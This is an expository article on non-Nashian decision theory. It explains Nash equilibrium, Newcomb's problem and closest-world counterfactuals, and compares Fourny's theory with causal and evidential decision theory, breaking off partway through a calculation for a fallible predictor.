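# Non-Nashian decision theory: how it is formalised and how it differs from causal and evidential decision theory

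## Nash equilibrium, Newcomb's problem and the origin of the non-Nashian proposal

Non-Nashian decision theory (NNDT) is a proposed account of rational choice for situations in which other people may predict what a person will do. Someone who follows it judges an option by asking what would have happened if they had chosen differently, assuming that the others would have foreseen that different choice too. In most of game theory, which follows the mathematician John Nash's work of around 1950, a player instead considers what they would gain by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The two approaches sometimes lead to the same choice, but they lead to opposite choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, two well-known puzzles about rational choice.

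Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, coined the name in 2019, but the idea goes back to a magazine column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's work on prediction and time.

### Games as tables and trees

Game theory studies how the choices of several agents combine into outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that these include outcomes none of the agents intended. Each player has to guess about the others and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, should ask how to respond to people who have their own beliefs about what that player will do.

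The simplest way to write a game down is a table, which theorists call the normal form. It lists the players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other suspect by staying silent, or defect by informing. The row player's payoff comes first:

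| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) treats payoffs purely as rankings, so a payoff of 1,000 is better than a payoff of 1 in the same way that a payoff of 2 is. Fourny's own solution for games in table form covers only pure strategies, in which a player picks a row or column outright, and not mixed strategies, in which the player chooses at random. It also assumes that no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. The sizes of payoffs start to matter when a player is unsure what an option will yield, because the option is then usually judged by its expected utility, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

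When players move in turn, a tree (the extensive form) represents the game better. Each fork is one player's decision and each tip is an outcome with its payoffs. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) give the assurance game as an example in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*. Peter moves first and can walk away, which leaves both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, Mary can cooperate, which gives each player 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. The textbook method, backward induction, starts from the last move. Mary would cheat because 2 is more than 1, and Peter foresees this and walks away. The result is called the subgame perfect equilibrium, although both players would do better if Peter trusted Mary and she cooperated.

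The prisoner's dilemma also ends badly. If the other suspect cooperates, defecting yields 3 rather than 2, and if the other defects, it yields 1 rather than 0. A strategy dominates an alternative if it does better whatever the others do, so defecting dominates cooperating for both players. Defecting also guarantees at least 1, while cooperating could yield 0. Each player's maximin payoff, the most that player can guarantee whatever the others do, is therefore 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives everyone at least their maximin payoff, and the only such outcomes in the table are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

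But mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 helps both suspects, while any move from one of the other three outcomes leaves at least one suspect worse off.

### One change at a time

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by a unilateral deviation, meaning a change of strategy by one player while all other strategies stay the same. To find one, go through the table entry by entry. At mutual cooperation the row player can look down the column and see a 3 in place of the 2, so that entry fails. Where one suspect cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can move from 0 to 1, so those two entries fail as well. At mutual defection a suspect who alone switches to cooperating falls from 1 to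 0. Nobody wants to move, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. (Other games have several. In chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, there are two, one for each answer to who swerves.)

The Nash equilibrium test covers only changes of strategy by one suspect at a time. It doesn't cover a move between (1, 1) and (2, 2), which requires both suspects to change. Both can see that they would be better off if they both switched, but neither treats this as a reason to switch.

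Nash equilibrium tests whether a player could do better by changing their choice while the other player's choice stays fixed. Holding it fixed seems reasonable for two people in separate rooms, because neither can affect what the other does. Fourny and colleagues reply that this reasoning confuses causal dependence with counterfactual dependence. One event depends causally on another if the other helps to bring it about. It depends counterfactually on the other if it would have been different had the other been different. They argue that a lack of causal dependence does not establish a lack of counterfactual dependence, and they offer measurements on a pair of entangled photons as a case of counterfactual dependence without causation.

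The logical point is fair, but the photons are weaker evidence than the group takes them to be. They show that two results can match although neither causes the other, which nobody disputes. They don't establish whether the far result *would have been* different had the near one been different, on which interpretations of quantum mechanics differ, or whether two suspects resemble two photons.

### Newcomb's problem

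The same disagreement appears with a single decision-maker in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and Martin Gardner popularised in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it had predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all of this.

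| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking only one box is that the predictor is almost always right, so people who do so can expect to leave with $1 million, while people who take both can expect $1,000. The argument for taking both boxes is dominance. The predictor has already decided whether to put the million in the box, and taking both adds $1,000 in either case.

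Philosophers have built two general theories around these arguments. In causal decision theory (CDT), an option is worth what it would bring about, holding fixed everything the choice cannot affect. In evidential decision theory (EDT), an option is worth the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had chosen it. CDT in its usual form recommends taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one.

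Fourny and colleagues trace the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to a counterfactual question. If an agent took both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and got $1,000, how much would she have got by taking only the opaque box? A two-boxer answers $0, because the opaque box would still have been empty. This means that the prediction was correct but could have been wrong. A one-boxer answers $1,000,000, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice too. On their reading, both agents maximise their payoff competently and differ only in whether they think the prediction would have changed with the choice.

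They describe this with an analogy from economics. In Cournot's model of competition, two firms set their output at the same time, each taking the other's as given. In Stackelberg's model, a leading firm moves first and takes into account how its rival will react. They say the one-boxer is in Stackelberg competition with the past, because she takes into account how the predictor reacted to the choice she is about to make. This is a claim only about what the predictor would have done, and it doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time.

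Many two-boxers will reject this even-handedness. They hold that a rational agent must treat the past as fixed, because the money is already either in the box or not, and that it is a mistake to reason as though this could still vary. Fourny and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on their resolution, but David Wolpert and Gregory Benford defended a similar view in 2013. They argued that the two camps use different and incompatible probability models of the problem, so that each answer is right for its own model. If so, the remaining question is which model describes a given predictor, and the standard description of the problem doesn't settle that.

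### From a magazine column to two equilibria

If the predictor is replaced with a second suspect, Newcomb's problem becomes very similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher David Lewis stated this connection in the title of his 1979 paper, "Prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem". Lewis was a two-boxer. The people who built a non-Nashian theory reasoned in the other direction, starting from the idea that it might be rational to cooperate.

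Hofstadter made that case in *Scientific American* in 1983, starting from the premise "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer". Two ideal reasoners in the same position will therefore both cooperate or both defect, and since a payoff of 2 each beats 1 each, they cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Fourny (2017) points out in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that this involves no telepathy, because the choices match only through both players applying the same logic to the same assumptions. Hofstadter also put a twenty-player version of the dilemma to a group of colleagues, including Gardner. According to Fourny, Gardner compared it to Newcomb's problem but still defected, with some regret.

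Superrationality is limited to symmetric games, in which the players could swap places without changing the game, because the argument that both players must choose alike depends on that symmetry. The game between a buyer and a seller is not symmetric, and neither is the one between Peter and Mary.

Dupuy approached the subject through the concept of time. In "Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities" (1992), he analysed Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma together and defended a weaker notion of free choice, on which an agent is free if she could have acted otherwise, even if someone would have correctly predicted whatever she did. In *Temps et rationalité* (1994), he examined behaviour that economists tend to dismiss as irrational, such as honouring sunk costs or copying others under uncertainty. He argued that in these cases the agent credits herself with power over the past and watches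 herself as if from outside.

People ordinarily reason in what Dupuy calls occurring time, in which the past is fixed and the future is open. In projected time, they reason as though everyone already knows the outcome, and would have known any other outcome had it been going to happen instead. By 2000, Dupuy had conjectured that if players reason this way in a game where they take turns, exactly one outcome is possible, and that this outcome is Pareto-optimal.

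*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime (2019)*, another of Fourny's papers, illustrates the assumption with a player called Mary. The other players anticipated the strategy she picks, and if she had picked a different one, they would have anticipated that instead. This assumption still leaves a theory to build, even though an agent whom everybody can predict may seem to have nothing left to decide. The theory has to solve a fixed-point problem, which is to find an outcome that the players would still bring about if they fully knew it was coming. Most outcomes fail this test because some player who foresaw them would do something else.

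Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Dupuy solved that problem for games in which players take turns and see every move. They proved all three parts of the conjecture, that the outcome exists, is unique and is Pareto-optimal. Fourny dates the proof to 2004, but the preprint came out only in 2014, and a book chapter followed in 2018. Dupuy had called the solution the projected equilibrium, and the three of them renamed it the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium (PPE).

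In December 2017, Fourny extended the approach to games in table form. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* describes the prediction in these games as happening "in another room" instead of in the past. The resulting Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium (PTE) does not require symmetry, which removes the main restriction on Hofstadter's argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, the PTE is mutual cooperation, but some games, including chicken, have no PTE.

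### The name, and who uses it

None of these early works uses the term "non-Nashian decision theory". In 2015, Fourny and colleagues used the term "one-boxer rationality" and listed "fixpoint rational" and "projected time rational" as alternatives. Fourny's October 2017 paper included "non-Nashian game theory" among its keywords. Fourny named the decision theory in the November 2019 revision of *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, which presents it as a third option beside CDT and EDT.

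Fourny modelled the term "non-Nashian" on "non-Euclidean". Nineteenth-century geometers dropped Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, kept the rest, and found that consistent geometries remained. Non-Nashian theories drop the assumption that everyone else's strategy stays fixed when one player's changes. Just as "non-Euclidean" covers several geometries that contradict one another, "non-Nashian" covers any theory that drops this assumption, whatever replaces it. Perfect prediction is the most extreme of the candidate replacements.

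The argument changed along with the name. In its earlier texts, the group wrote of correlation. In 2015 it equated counterfactual dependence with statistical dependence, which runs equally in both directions, and as late as February 2019 the abstract of the PTE paper described a decision as "perfectly correlated" with its anticipation. This view is hard to distinguish from EDT, which also relies on what a choice is evidence for. In the November revision, Fourny denies the equivalence outright, insisting that the theory uses counterfactual statements, which may hold in one direction and fail in the other, whereas EDT uses conditional probabilities. By February 2020 the abstract of *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* described the anticipation as "counterfactually dependent" on the decision. So the claim that NNDT is a separate theory, and not EDT applied to games, is a late addition, and it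 depends on the details of those counterfactuals.

Hardly anyone outside Fourny's circle uses the label. Felipe Sulser's 2019 master's thesis has "non-Nashian game theory" in its title, but Sulser wrote it at ETH Zürich and supplied some of the PTE paper's counterexamples. Fourny describes a growing non-Nashian literature, but most of it was classified that way by Fourny. It includes work by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass on "translucent" players, who suspect that a change of strategy might leak out. Fourny also includes Hofstadter's work, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin's work on games with turns, and Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code.

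Some theories that sound non-Nashian are Nashian. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the players receive linked signals before they move, so their actions match up. Fourny still classifies it as Nashian because each player tests a change of plan while the other players' plans stay the same.

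## Setting up the problem: possible worlds and the choice of counterfactuals

Decision theorists can state the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers exactly by listing the possible worlds and adding a rule for finding the world that would have been actual if the agent had chosen differently. CDT, EDT and NNDT can all start from the same list. CDT and NNDT also need such a rule, but they disagree about which one.

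### Four worlds

A possible world is one complete way things could go. Only two facts matter in Newcomb's problem: how many boxes the agent takes, and how many the predictor expected her to take. That gives four worlds. In the labels below, the first digit stands for the choice and the second for the prediction.

| World | Agent takes | Predictor expected | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| w11 | one box | one box | $1,000,000 |
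| w12 | one box | both boxes | $0 |
| w21 | both boxes | one box | $1,001,000 |
| w22 | both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 |

The table needs no separate column for the opaque box's contents because the prediction determines them. The box contains the million in w11 and w21 but not in w12 and w22.

An event is a set of worlds. The event that the agent takes one box, A1, is {w11, w12}, and the event that she takes both, A2, is {w21, w22}. The event that the predictor expected one box, P1, is {w11, w21}, and the event that the predictor expected two, P2, is {w12, w22}. The event that the prediction is correct is {w11, w22}.

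The agent usually can't tell which world she is in. The worlds she can't rule out are called accessible, and she knows an event if every accessible world lies in it. If she has decided to take one box but has no idea what the predictor expected, w11 and w12 are accessible. Both lie in A1, so she knows that she is taking one box. Only w11 lies in P1, so she doesn't know that the million is there. For an undecided agent who trusts the predictor completely, the accessible worlds are w11 and w22, so she knows that the prediction is correct but not what it is.

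In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny's definition of knowledge reverses the inclusion, putting the event inside the accessible set. This must be a slip, since an agent who could rule nothing out would then know everything. The economist Giacomo Bonanno states the inclusion correctly in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). Fourny's treatment of Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on this definition.

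Knowledge also requires the actual world to be among the accessible ones. Without that requirement, the definition describes belief, which can be false. Under Fourny's perfect prediction, by contrast, the actual world is the only one accessible to anyone.

### Two closest-world functions

Even an agent who knows everything about her own world can't compare her options unless she also knows what would have happened had she chosen differently. In w11 she knows that she is getting $1,000,000, but not what she would have got by taking both boxes. The "if ... then" of elementary logic doesn't settle this, because such a statement is true whenever its first half is false. She doesn't take both boxes in w11, so "if she takes both boxes, the opaque box is full" and "if she takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty" are both true there.

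Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a more useful conditional in 1968 and 1973. They imagined the possible worlds arranged around the actual one by similarity. A closest-world function f takes a world w and an event A, and returns the closest world to w in which A is true. The counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be the case", which logicians write A > B, is true at w if B is true at f(w, A). If A is already true at w, then the closest such world is w itself. (Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest, but four worlds don't call for that complication.)

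The formalism does not specify what makes one world closer than another. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because the bridge is more likely to be on fire than all his level-headed friends are to have gone crazy at the same moment. He treats a world where the bridge is on fire as closer than the one his father had in mind, where the bridge is fine and his friends jump anyway.

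In Newcomb's problem, one can likewise keep the prediction the same or keep it correct. The table shows where the agent would have ended up under each rule if she had made the other choice.

| Actual world | Prediction stays the same | Prediction stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| w11 ($1,000,000) | w21 ($1,001,000) | w22 ($1,000) |
| w22 ($1,000) | w12 ($0) | w11 ($1,000,000) |
| w12 ($0) | w22 ($1,000) | w22 ($1,000) |
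| w21 ($1,001,000) | w11 ($1,000,000) | w11 ($1,000,000) |

*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) works out one entry in each column, and the other entries follow from the same two rules. Under the fixed-prediction function, which CDT uses, the one-boxer in w11 has passed up $1,000, and the two-boxer in w22 has done as well as she could. Under the correct-prediction function, which NNDT uses, the one-boxer has done as well as she could, and the two-boxer has passed up $999,000.

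The functions agree in the last two rows, where the predictor has made a mistake, because changing only the choice makes the prediction correct. So the dispute concerns only the worlds in which the predictor was right, although with a good predictor that is nearly every case.

The ideal form of NNDT goes further than the right-hand column. Fourny wants the statement "if she had taken one box, the predictor would have expected one box" to be true in every world. It is false in w12, where she takes one box and the predictor expected both. Fourny therefore assumes that the prediction is correct in all possible worlds, which removes w12 and w21 from the list. w22 is then the only world in which she takes both boxes, so the closest-world function must select it for that choice. The shorter list is incompatible with CDT, which uses w12 and w21 to evaluate a change of mind.

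### What the problem leaves out

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which column to use. This is what Fourny means by calling the problem underspecified, and Fourny and colleagues had earlier written that the omission is deliberate. The statement gives the rule for filling the box and a record of past games, which in one of Fourny's versions is a thousand correct predictions out of a thousand.

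Each of those thousand games turned out like w11 or w22. A two-boxer can accept this record and still hold that every prediction would have been wrong if the player had switched, while a one-boxer holds that every prediction would still have been right. Another thousand games wouldn't settle the disagreement, since each player chooses only once per game and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

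In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson make a stronger complaint. They argue that the set-up generates a regress, so the problem is ill-formed and has no solution. Fourny's complaint is easier to resolve, because the problem has a solution once someone supplies a closest-world function.

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks the wording does favour one answer. The agent is supposed to be very confident that the predictor has predicted her choice correctly. Dorst doubts that she could be if she also believed that the predictor gets it wrong in many of the nearby worlds where she faces the same choice, since for all she knows she is in one of them. Dorst concludes that she should think the predictor is reliable across nearby worlds, and from this derives both of NNDT's counterfactuals, that the predictor would have foreseen one box if she took one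 and both if she took both.

Dorst admits that the argument rests largely on intuition, and it also has a gap. A predictor can be right in almost all nearby worlds and still be wrong in the closest world where the agent chooses differently. This happens if, in that world, she changes her mind at the last second, after the predictor has made its prediction. Such worlds may be rare enough for her to ignore when she asks whether the prediction is correct, but still be the relevant ones when she asks what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

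A fuller description of the predictor narrows the gap. Dorst imagines a deterministic world in which the predictor knows the laws of nature and the relevant earlier facts, and calculates the agent's choice from them. If the agent had chosen differently under the same laws, some earlier fact would have been different, and the predictor would have taken it into account. A two-boxer has to say that if she had chosen differently, the laws would have failed for a moment.

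### Dependence without causation

The correct-prediction function makes an earlier event depend on a later choice counterfactually but not causally, a distinction Dupuy makes. Fourny bases the distinction on physics. In his account, one event can cause another only if the second lies in the first's future light cone, the region of space and time that light leaving the first event could reach. The prediction lies outside the choice's future light cone, so the choice doesn't cause it. Lewis had made the two kinds of dependence much harder to distinguish, because he defined causal dependence in terms of counterfactual dependence.

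Dorst gives an example of dependence without causation. Someone has one chance in her life to go to the zoo, and it is today. If she goes, then a year ago she was one year away from going to the zoo, and if she stays at home, she wasn't. A truth about last year depends on what she does now, though nobody would say that she causes it. This proves that a fact can depend on an act without being caused by it, but the truth about last year is partly a truth about today. The money in the box is different, because someone could have photographed it last night.

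Dupuy and Fourny rely instead on the entangled particles. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny imagines two physicists, Peter and Mary, who are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Each measures the spin of one of the two particles along the same axis. Up and down are equally likely, but the results always match. So Fourny says that if Peter had found down instead of up, Mary would have found down too.

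This case has four possible combinations of results, and quantum theory gives the two mismatched ones a probability of zero. If the closest world has to obey quantum theory and begin with the same pair of particles, its results must match. The case therefore resembles Newcomb's problem with w12 and w21 excluded. In Newcomb's problem itself, no law excludes those two worlds, and the only evidence against them is the predictor's good record.

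The analogy also fails because Peter chooses only the axis, not his result, and according to quantum theory his choice makes no difference to the probabilities of Mary's results. The particles therefore link one outcome to another, whereas NNDT requires a link between a choice and a prediction. Fourny responds by treating the universe as a player that picks the results, which is a large extra assumption.

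In 1999, the philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green tried to describe a version with people in place of particles. Bonanno reports that they suggested the laws of nature might force two players to choose alike, although neither player's choice caused the other's. They conceded that this interpretation may be controversial. Their example is of the right kind because it links two choices, but it remains hypothetical.

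### The objection from the fixed past

Fourny borrows the closest-world formalism from Lewis, but Lewis would have objected to its use in NNDT. To work out what would have happened if someone had struck a match, Lewis kept history the same until shortly before, made the smallest change that gets the match struck, and let events unfold under the usual laws. On this reading, the future depends counterfactually on the present, but the past does not. A counterfactual in which a different present implies a different past is called a *backtracking* counterfactual. Lewis accepted that some contexts call for backtracking, but held that the ordinary reading excludes it.

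If the agent is in w11, Lewis's method leads to w21, where the money is already in the box, a small change in her head makes her take both boxes, and she leaves with $1,001,000. Fourny acknowledges that Lewis tied the closeness of two worlds to how much of space and time they share, and by that measure w21 is closer to w11 than w22 is. NNDT therefore keeps Lewis's formalism but replaces his standard of similarity.

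The choice of counterfactuals matters for decisions, as an example from Dmitri Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) shows. Two people are on a roof with no safety net below. One tells the other that if she were to jump, she would die. She answers that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net and she would live. Gallow observes that neither seems to have said anything false. But her backtracking counterfactual would be a terrible guide to whether to jump. Critics of NNDT can say that one-boxers use the same sort of reasoning when they say the million would be there if they took one box.

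Defenders of NNDT can reply that the cases differ, because a thousand games show that people who take one box find a million dollars, while no record shows that people who jump find nets. But EDT would use exactly this kind of record of what people found after choosing. To be a separate theory, NNDT needs a justification for its closest-world function that goes beyond such evidence but still falls short of causation.

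### Replies to the objection

Some philosophers doubt that Lewis's account works even in ordinary cases. Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (1984) offers an analysis that allows forward and backward counterfactuals together. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that for thermodynamically irreversible processes, Lewis's analysis often fails to yield the asymmetry in which the future depends on the past but the past does not depend on the future.

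Determinism raises a further problem, because under deterministic laws a different choice requires either a violation of the laws or a different beginning of the universe. Gallow points out that standard theories must accept one or the other, even though it seems that a different choice would have involved neither. But he regards this as a reason to find better counterfactuals that hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't cause. That would repair the counterfactuals two-boxers rely on, so the problems with Lewis's analysis do not yet support the ones NNDT uses.

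Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended backtracking more directly. He accepted that similarity is vague enough to permit both readings but argued that the backtracking one suits this decision. The agent is practically certain that, whatever she does, the predictor will turn out to have been right. If she uses the ordinary reading, she compares her options using worlds that she is almost sure won't come about. This is a reason to prefer one function to the other, which the formalism alone doesn't provide. But it concerns what the agent expects to be true, and a two-boxer will answer that expecting an outcome is different from being able to bring it about.

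Other replies concern language and logic. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English requires the non-backtracking reading, since people readily use the backtracking one. If English did require it, one of these two statements would be false even of a predictor who is never in fact wrong: "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" and "if I took both, the predictor would have foreseen it".

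John Martin Fischer instead argued that a two-boxer can grant the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that the argument is ingenious but fails. It seems hard to make the argument succeed. Dominance compares w11 with w21 and w12 with w22, but once a two-boxer grants that switching from w11 would have led to w22, she needs some other reason to care about the comparison with w21.

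### Two notions of free choice

Fourny replies that the fixed-prediction function depends on an optional assumption about freedom, which he calls *independent free choice*. Under this assumption, for any event Q outside the future light cone of the decision and any option A, Q is true exactly when A > Q is true. So if the million is in the box, it would have been there under either choice. The assumption also requires the decision to be statistically uncorrelated with Q, meaning that learning the choice wouldn't change the probability of Q.

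NNDT replaces this with *contingent free choice*, Fourny's name for the weaker freedom that Dupuy defended. It requires only that, for each option, the agent takes that option in some possible world. The worlds w11 and w22 are enough to meet this requirement.

The forum post *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* helps explain the appeal of this view. Only one choice ever actually happens, so an agent has options only within counterfactuals that someone has constructed. The fact that she was always going to get a particular outcome doesn't limit those counterfactuals. But this also means that her freedom doesn't determine how to construct them.

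Contingent free choice permits the correct-prediction function without requiring it, and Fourny describes correct prediction in all worlds as an assumption one may add. Lewis was a compatibilist, someone who thinks that freedom and determinism can both be real, and he still took both boxes. One can therefore use the weaker notion of freedom to answer the objection that a predictable agent doesn't really choose, but not to show that she ought to take one box.

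The dispute also involves freedom in another way. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Two-boxers usually answer that the people who left with $1,000 never had an opportunity to get more, because the opaque box was empty. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tests this answer against Frankfurt cases, in which a bystander would have stepped in if the agent had been about to choose differently, but never needs to. Many philosophers say that such an agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says so can't also use the two-boxers' answer. His argument doesn't apply to two-boxers who reject that view.

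### Bonanno on the prisoner's dilemma

The same dispute arises in the prisoner's dilemma, which involves no predictor or earlier event. Bonanno starts from a minimal definition of rationality, under which a choice is rational if it is the best one given the person's preferences and beliefs. A player might believe that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She then expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is rational for her, and anyone who disagrees has to find fault with her belief.

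Bonanno models the belief with two worlds. Both players cooperate in one and both defect in the other. The player believes that she is in the first, and when she supposes that she defects, her closest-world function selects the second. The function describes what she believes would happen, and she may be wrong. If someone has swapped the labels on the hot and cold taps, a person who wants hot water and doesn't know about the swap is still rational to turn the tap marked "hot". For the same reason, Bonanno holds that a player's rationality depends on her own counterfactual beliefs, not on the true counterfactuals.

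The cooperating player's beliefs are coherent, but they violate a condition that most game theorists take for granted. The condition is that when a player supposes she plays something else, the choices she considers possible for the others stay the same. Robert Aumann's 1987 definition of rationality builds this in by evaluating every strategy against the player's actual beliefs. Oliver Board showed in 2006 that a definition using explicit counterfactuals matches Aumann's only if the players' beliefs satisfy the condition. Without the condition, a player can be rational in Board's sense and cooperate.

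Supporters of the condition say that a player who drops it must believe that her choice causes the other player's choice. Bonanno answers that she may instead believe that the two choices have a common cause. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn used that idea to build a solution concept called the dependency equilibrium, which permits mutual cooperation. Bonanno adds that game theorists already allow a third player to think that two others will act alike, perhaps because they went to the same business school.

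The business school example supports less than Bonanno needs. The third player is predicting what two other people will do and can't influence either of them. A player who went to the same school as her opponent has evidence about what the opponent will do, but she still has to decide whether it makes sense to choose an action because of what it is evidence for. Causal decision theorists say it doesn't, and they usually have common-cause cases like this one in mind.

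Bonanno concludes that the cooperator's beliefs may be far-fetched but are "not necessarily irrational". This is a weak standard, since the same bare definition implies that followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping acted rationally when they sold their homes because they expected the Rapture on 21 May 2011. Bonanno thus defends an NNDT agent against the charge of incoherence, but gives nobody else a reason to share the agent's beliefs.

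Bonanno also doubts that deliberation needs counterfactuals. Someone deciding whether to leave the office at four thinks about what will happen *if she leaves*, and "if I had left" makes sense only after she has stayed. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi, hold that a person can't deliberate about a choice if she already knows what she will choose. If they are right, NNDT has a further problem, because perfect prediction means that the agent knows everything about the actual world, including her own decision.

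### A third theory, or CDT with other counterfactuals?

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave CDT its best-known formula in 1978. To find the value of an option A, take each state S that the world might be in, multiply the payoff of A in S by the probability that S would obtain if the agent chose A, and add up the results:

value of A = sum over all S of P(A > S) × payoff(A, S)

NNDT uses the same formula. Gibbard and Harper derived two-boxing from it by adding the premise that the money would be there under one choice if and only if it would be there under the other. NNDT replaces that premise with the assumption that the prediction would have been correct either way, so the formula favours taking one box.

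This makes it natural to regard NNDT as CDT with different counterfactuals, and Fourny once described it in much that way. The September 2019 version of *Contingent free choice* says that the approach is that of CDT in that it uses counterfactuals, but with a weaker notion of free choice. Fourny named NNDT as a separate theory only two months later. The mathematics for a single decision-maker is older than NNDT. Dorst showed in 2013 that Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends taking one box if the predictor is reliable enough across nearby worlds.

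The case for calling NNDT a separate theory is that causal decision theorists use counterfactuals only because counterfactuals are supposed to track causes. If the counterfactuals no longer do so, a causal decision theorist can discard the formula and keep the theory, which is one of the responses Dorst considers. Dorst leans towards keeping the formula and accepting that it is sometimes rational to take one box. NNDT deserves a different name given how CDT's supporters understand CDT. But it adds an assumption about predictors to the older formula, and the more original part of Fourny's work is his use of that assumption in games.

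One of Fourny's explanations makes his account harder to distinguish from causal decision theory. To show how a choice could matter to the prediction, he suggests that the agent may be unable to tell whether she is really deciding or is a simulation that the predictor is running. If she might be the simulation, her choice might *cause* the prediction, and a causal decision theorist could take one box for that reason without any backtracking.

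The difference from EDT is easier to establish. EDT works with probabilities over the accessible worlds and uses the probability of the million given that the agent takes both boxes. If she is certain that she will take only one box, taking both has probability zero, and the conditional probability is undefined on the usual definition. A closest-world function can still map w11 to w22, even if w22 is inaccessible.

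The two can also give different numbers when both apply. Suppose, for illustration, that w11, w12, w21 and w22 have probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and that the counterfactuals are those in the correct-prediction column of the earlier table. The probability that the million *would be* there if she took one box is 0.9, since this holds in every world except w12. The probability that it would be there if she took both is 0.1, since this holds only in w21. The conditional probabilities that EDT uses are about 0.86 for one box (0.6 divided by 0.7) and 0.33 for both (0.1 divided by 0.3).

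EDT's figures, weighted by the probabilities of the two choices (0.7 and 0.3), add up to 0.7, the overall probability that the million is there. The counterfactual figures, weighted the same way, add up to 0.66. They violate the law of total probability, as Fourny says counterfactual probabilities can, so they can't be conditional probabilities.

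## Calculating Newcomb's problem under the three theories

CDT, EDT and NNDT all value an option by its expected payoff. Newcomb's problem has only two states, since the opaque box is either full or empty. The theories differ over which probability to use for a state S when the agent considers an option A.

| Theory | Value of option A | Assumption about the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | sum over S of P(A > S) × payoff(A, S) | It would have been the same whatever the choice, so P(A > S) = P(S) |
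| EDT | sum over S of P(S given A) × payoff(A, S) | The choice is evidence of it |
| NNDT | sum over S of P(A > S) × payoff(A, S) | It would have been different if the choice had been different |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the CDT formula to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, six years before Gibbard and Harper published the formula.

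### A predictor who is never wrong

Fourny works out all three values in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*. For CDT, let q be the probability that the million is in the opaque box.

One box: 1,000,000 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,001,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to estimate it.

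For EDT, the box is certainly full given that the agent takes one box, and certainly empty given that she takes both.

One box: 1,000,000 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,001,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

NNDT gives the same totals as EDT. It assumes the prediction would have been correct whatever she chose, so the opaque box would certainly be full if she took one box and certainly empty if she took both. Fourny accepts that the calculation resembles EDT's but insists that the reasoning is very different, because in NNDT a choice has a "counterfactual impact" on the prediction rather than merely being evidence about it. These sums can't confirm that difference, since the two theories use the same probabilities here, all 0 or 1. The founding paper considers only a perfect predictor, so we have to try a predictor who makes mistakes to find out whether NNDT and EDT ever give different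 advice.

### A predictor who makes mistakes

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever option the agent takes. EDT then gives these values:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,001,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

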